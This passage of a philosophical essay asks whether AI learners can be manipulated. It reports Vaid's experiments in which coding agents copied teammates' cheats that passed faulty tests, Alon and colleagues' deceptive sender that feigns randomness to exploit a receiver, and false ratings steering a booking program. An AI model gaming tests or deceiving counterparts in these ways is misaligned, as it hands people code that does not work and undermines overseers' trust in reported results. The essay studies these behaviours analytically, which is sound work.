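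The cheating teammates were manipulative by the learning-process criterion, because they changed what others had learned about passing the tests without changing what any submission would earn. But each cheater was only trying to get its own code accepted, and presumably would have submitted the same code whatever its teammates did later, so it fails the test of intent. It didn't deceive its teammates either, since its cheat really had been accepted. It seems more accurate to say that the cheaters set a bad example than that they manipulated their teammates.

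In most of the other experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, often by copying code from a real cheater. Vaid did intend the influence in these cases, but an agent reading the record couldn't have told a planted cheat from a genuine one. Under definitions based only on what happens to the target, the planted and genuine records therefore count the same.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading in a similar way outside such experiments, through a message board that agents used. It is unclear how strongly the board affected them, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem, since the researcher decided which agents would see a cheat.

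### Agents that notice something is wrong

A target can sometimes tell that something is wrong without knowing what. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) gave programs this ability in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. In one of their games, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything that round.

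The receiver assumes that the sender either makes offers at random or is one of two self-interested types, which start with low offers and raise them after a rejection. Rejecting low offers raises later offers only from the self-interested types, so the receiver accepts whatever it is offered by a sender it believes is random. A more sophisticated sender can simulate this reasoning and exploit it by pretending to be random.

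Suppose the receiver starts by giving each type a probability of 1/3, and the sender opens by offering half the money. A random sender picks each of 11 possible offers equally often. If each self-interested type would open this generously only 1 percent of the time, the probability that the sender is random becomes:

(1/11) / (1/11 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.82

The sender can then offer very little, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. In the simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

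Alon and colleagues define a deceptive policy as one that knowingly gives the target a false belief, gets the target to act in the deceiver's favour, and earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy. The target has a false belief when it considers some other type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type. These conditions can all be calculated, so a functional notion of belief is precise enough for this game. They also classify opponent shaping as "direct manipulation", because the shaper interferes with the target's learning for its own benefit. This is close to the learning-process criterion, but it also requires that the shaper benefit.

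To protect the receiver, Alon and colleagues had it simulate each type of sender it knew about, then check whether the offers looked typical of that type and whether its own total earnings were about what it should expect. If no type passed both checks, the receiver rejected every later offer. This cost the receiver money too, but the threat forced the sender to make more generous offers, and the gap between their earnings narrowed. With strict settings, however, the receiver sometimes mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and lost money by refusing to deal with it. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive check could help explain suspicious or conspiratorial thinking in people.

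The receiver can now detect that the sender doesn't match any type it knows, but it never works out what the sender is doing, so it is harder to say whether the influence is covert. A sender that knows how the checks work can also stay just within their limits and keep part of its advantage.

### Substitutes for the tests

The test of intent carries over to artificial learners with little change, because it concerns the influencer. The other tests need a substitute for something in the target:

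| Test | Substitute when the target is a program | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the influence change its beliefs? | Compare its predictions, or a probe's readings, with and without the influence | Whether the program understands or accepts anything |
| Was the influence covert? | See whether the program, or the people running it, could detect it | The difference between flagging an anomaly and being aware of it |
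| Did it bypass rational agency? | See whether it would also work on an ideal learner with the same evidence | Whether the program's objective gives it reasons of its own |
| Did it change its preferences? | Train a copy without the influence and compare what the two pursue | Whether either would endorse the change |
| Would it survive disclosure? | Add an explanation to the program's context and try again | Whether the new response reflects a settled view |
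| Did it harm the target? | Measure the loss by the program's objective | Whether a low score is bad for the program |

These tests are easier to apply to programs in one respect, because researchers can train two copies of a program from the same starting point and influence only one. Nobody can rerun a jazz listener's year without her music app. Researchers still have to choose a baseline, for example by deciding whether the other copy receives random messages or none.

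Disclosure is also easy to arrange, and some of Vaid's conditions resemble it. Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record merely described what teammates had done left copying at 80 percent. If disclosure is the criterion for manipulation, the result therefore depends on the model and on what we disclose. Only the people training the pole-balancing network, not the network itself, can understand an explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest that trainers remove inputs an outsider might control.

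### Treating a machine as a machine

Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that we call influence manipulation when it looks to us like operating a machine. He calls this "mechanification". He thinks persuasion by argument is usually too entangled with other kinds of influence for non-rational influence to be what distinguishes manipulation.

Cohen's metaphor of treating the target as a machine becomes literal when the target is a program. Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody can manipulate a program in Cohen's sense, but part of the idea still applies if a program can be influenced in more than one way. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated when nobody warned them, compared with 18 of 84 after a teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. An agent that responds to a relevant warning can be given something like a reason.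 Steering it through a quirk in its weights would then be more like operating a machine, so the contrast that Cohen's metaphor depends on would still exist. It does not exist for the pole-balancing network, which cannot be given a reason.

A sceptic could reply that a warning is also just an input that changes an output. But the same warning would make sense to a person or to a different model, whereas a quirk works only on networks that share it. (The adversary's messages did work on networks it had never met, but those had gone through the same kind of training.)

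Cohen also treats manipulation as a cluster concept, one with many typical features, none of which is necessary. The ten criteria include intention, exploiting psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, acting for the influencer's own sake, and making the target a pawn in a larger plan. The adversary that redirected the robot arm meets several of these if we allow functional substitutes, while Vaid's cheating teammates meet few. On this approach, we can call a program a less typical victim of manipulation than a person without deciding whether it is a real victim.

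According to Cohen, calling an influence manipulative does not show that it is wrong. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he argues that treating people as if they were machines need not disrespect them, since politeness and play often involve manipulation. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he adds that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of manipulation.

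### Who is wronged

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulating people is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it takes away their agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist reason is that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about what is good for them. The Kantian reason applies to a program only if the program has the relevant kind of agency or dignity, while the welfarist reason can apply to the people a program acts for.

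Suppose a traveller uses a program that books hotels for her and learns from other guests' ratings. A hotel submits false ratings, the program starts booking it, and the traveller pays for worse rooms. Her own beliefs and preferences may not have changed, so by most definitions the hotel has not manipulated *her*.

If manipulation requires a target with reasons of its own, and the program has none, the hotel has manipulated nobody, but it has defrauded the traveller by interfering with a tool she uses. If a functional notion is enough, the hotel has manipulated the program and wronged the traveller by doing so. The traveller is the victim in both cases, but the functional description is more useful for preventing the harm because it directs attention to how the program learns from ratings.

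The stricter view better explains what is special about manipulating people. Tonya might have reason to regret that Irving manipulated her, even though it kept her away from an abusive partner. If the false ratings happened to lead to better rooms, the program would have no such complaint, though the traveller might, because she had entrusted the choice to her program and not to the hotel.

A program that had reasons of its own could also have a complaint. The pole-balancing network is very unlikely to have any. Language models are harder to judge because they can discuss reasons and change their answers in response, but they learned from text written by people who do both.

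If the wrong lies in what happens to the people a learner serves, that explains why nobody seems to have wronged the naive learner that M-FOS exploited, since no one depended on how well it did. But harming those people doesn't always wrong them. If someone sets up fake email addresses to mislead a program that sends spam, the spammer loses money but has no right to complain.

In Vaid's teams, the people at risk would be those who need working code and receive code that only passes a faulty test. No manipulator is responsible for that harm, but whoever sets the acceptance criteria could prevent some of it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.
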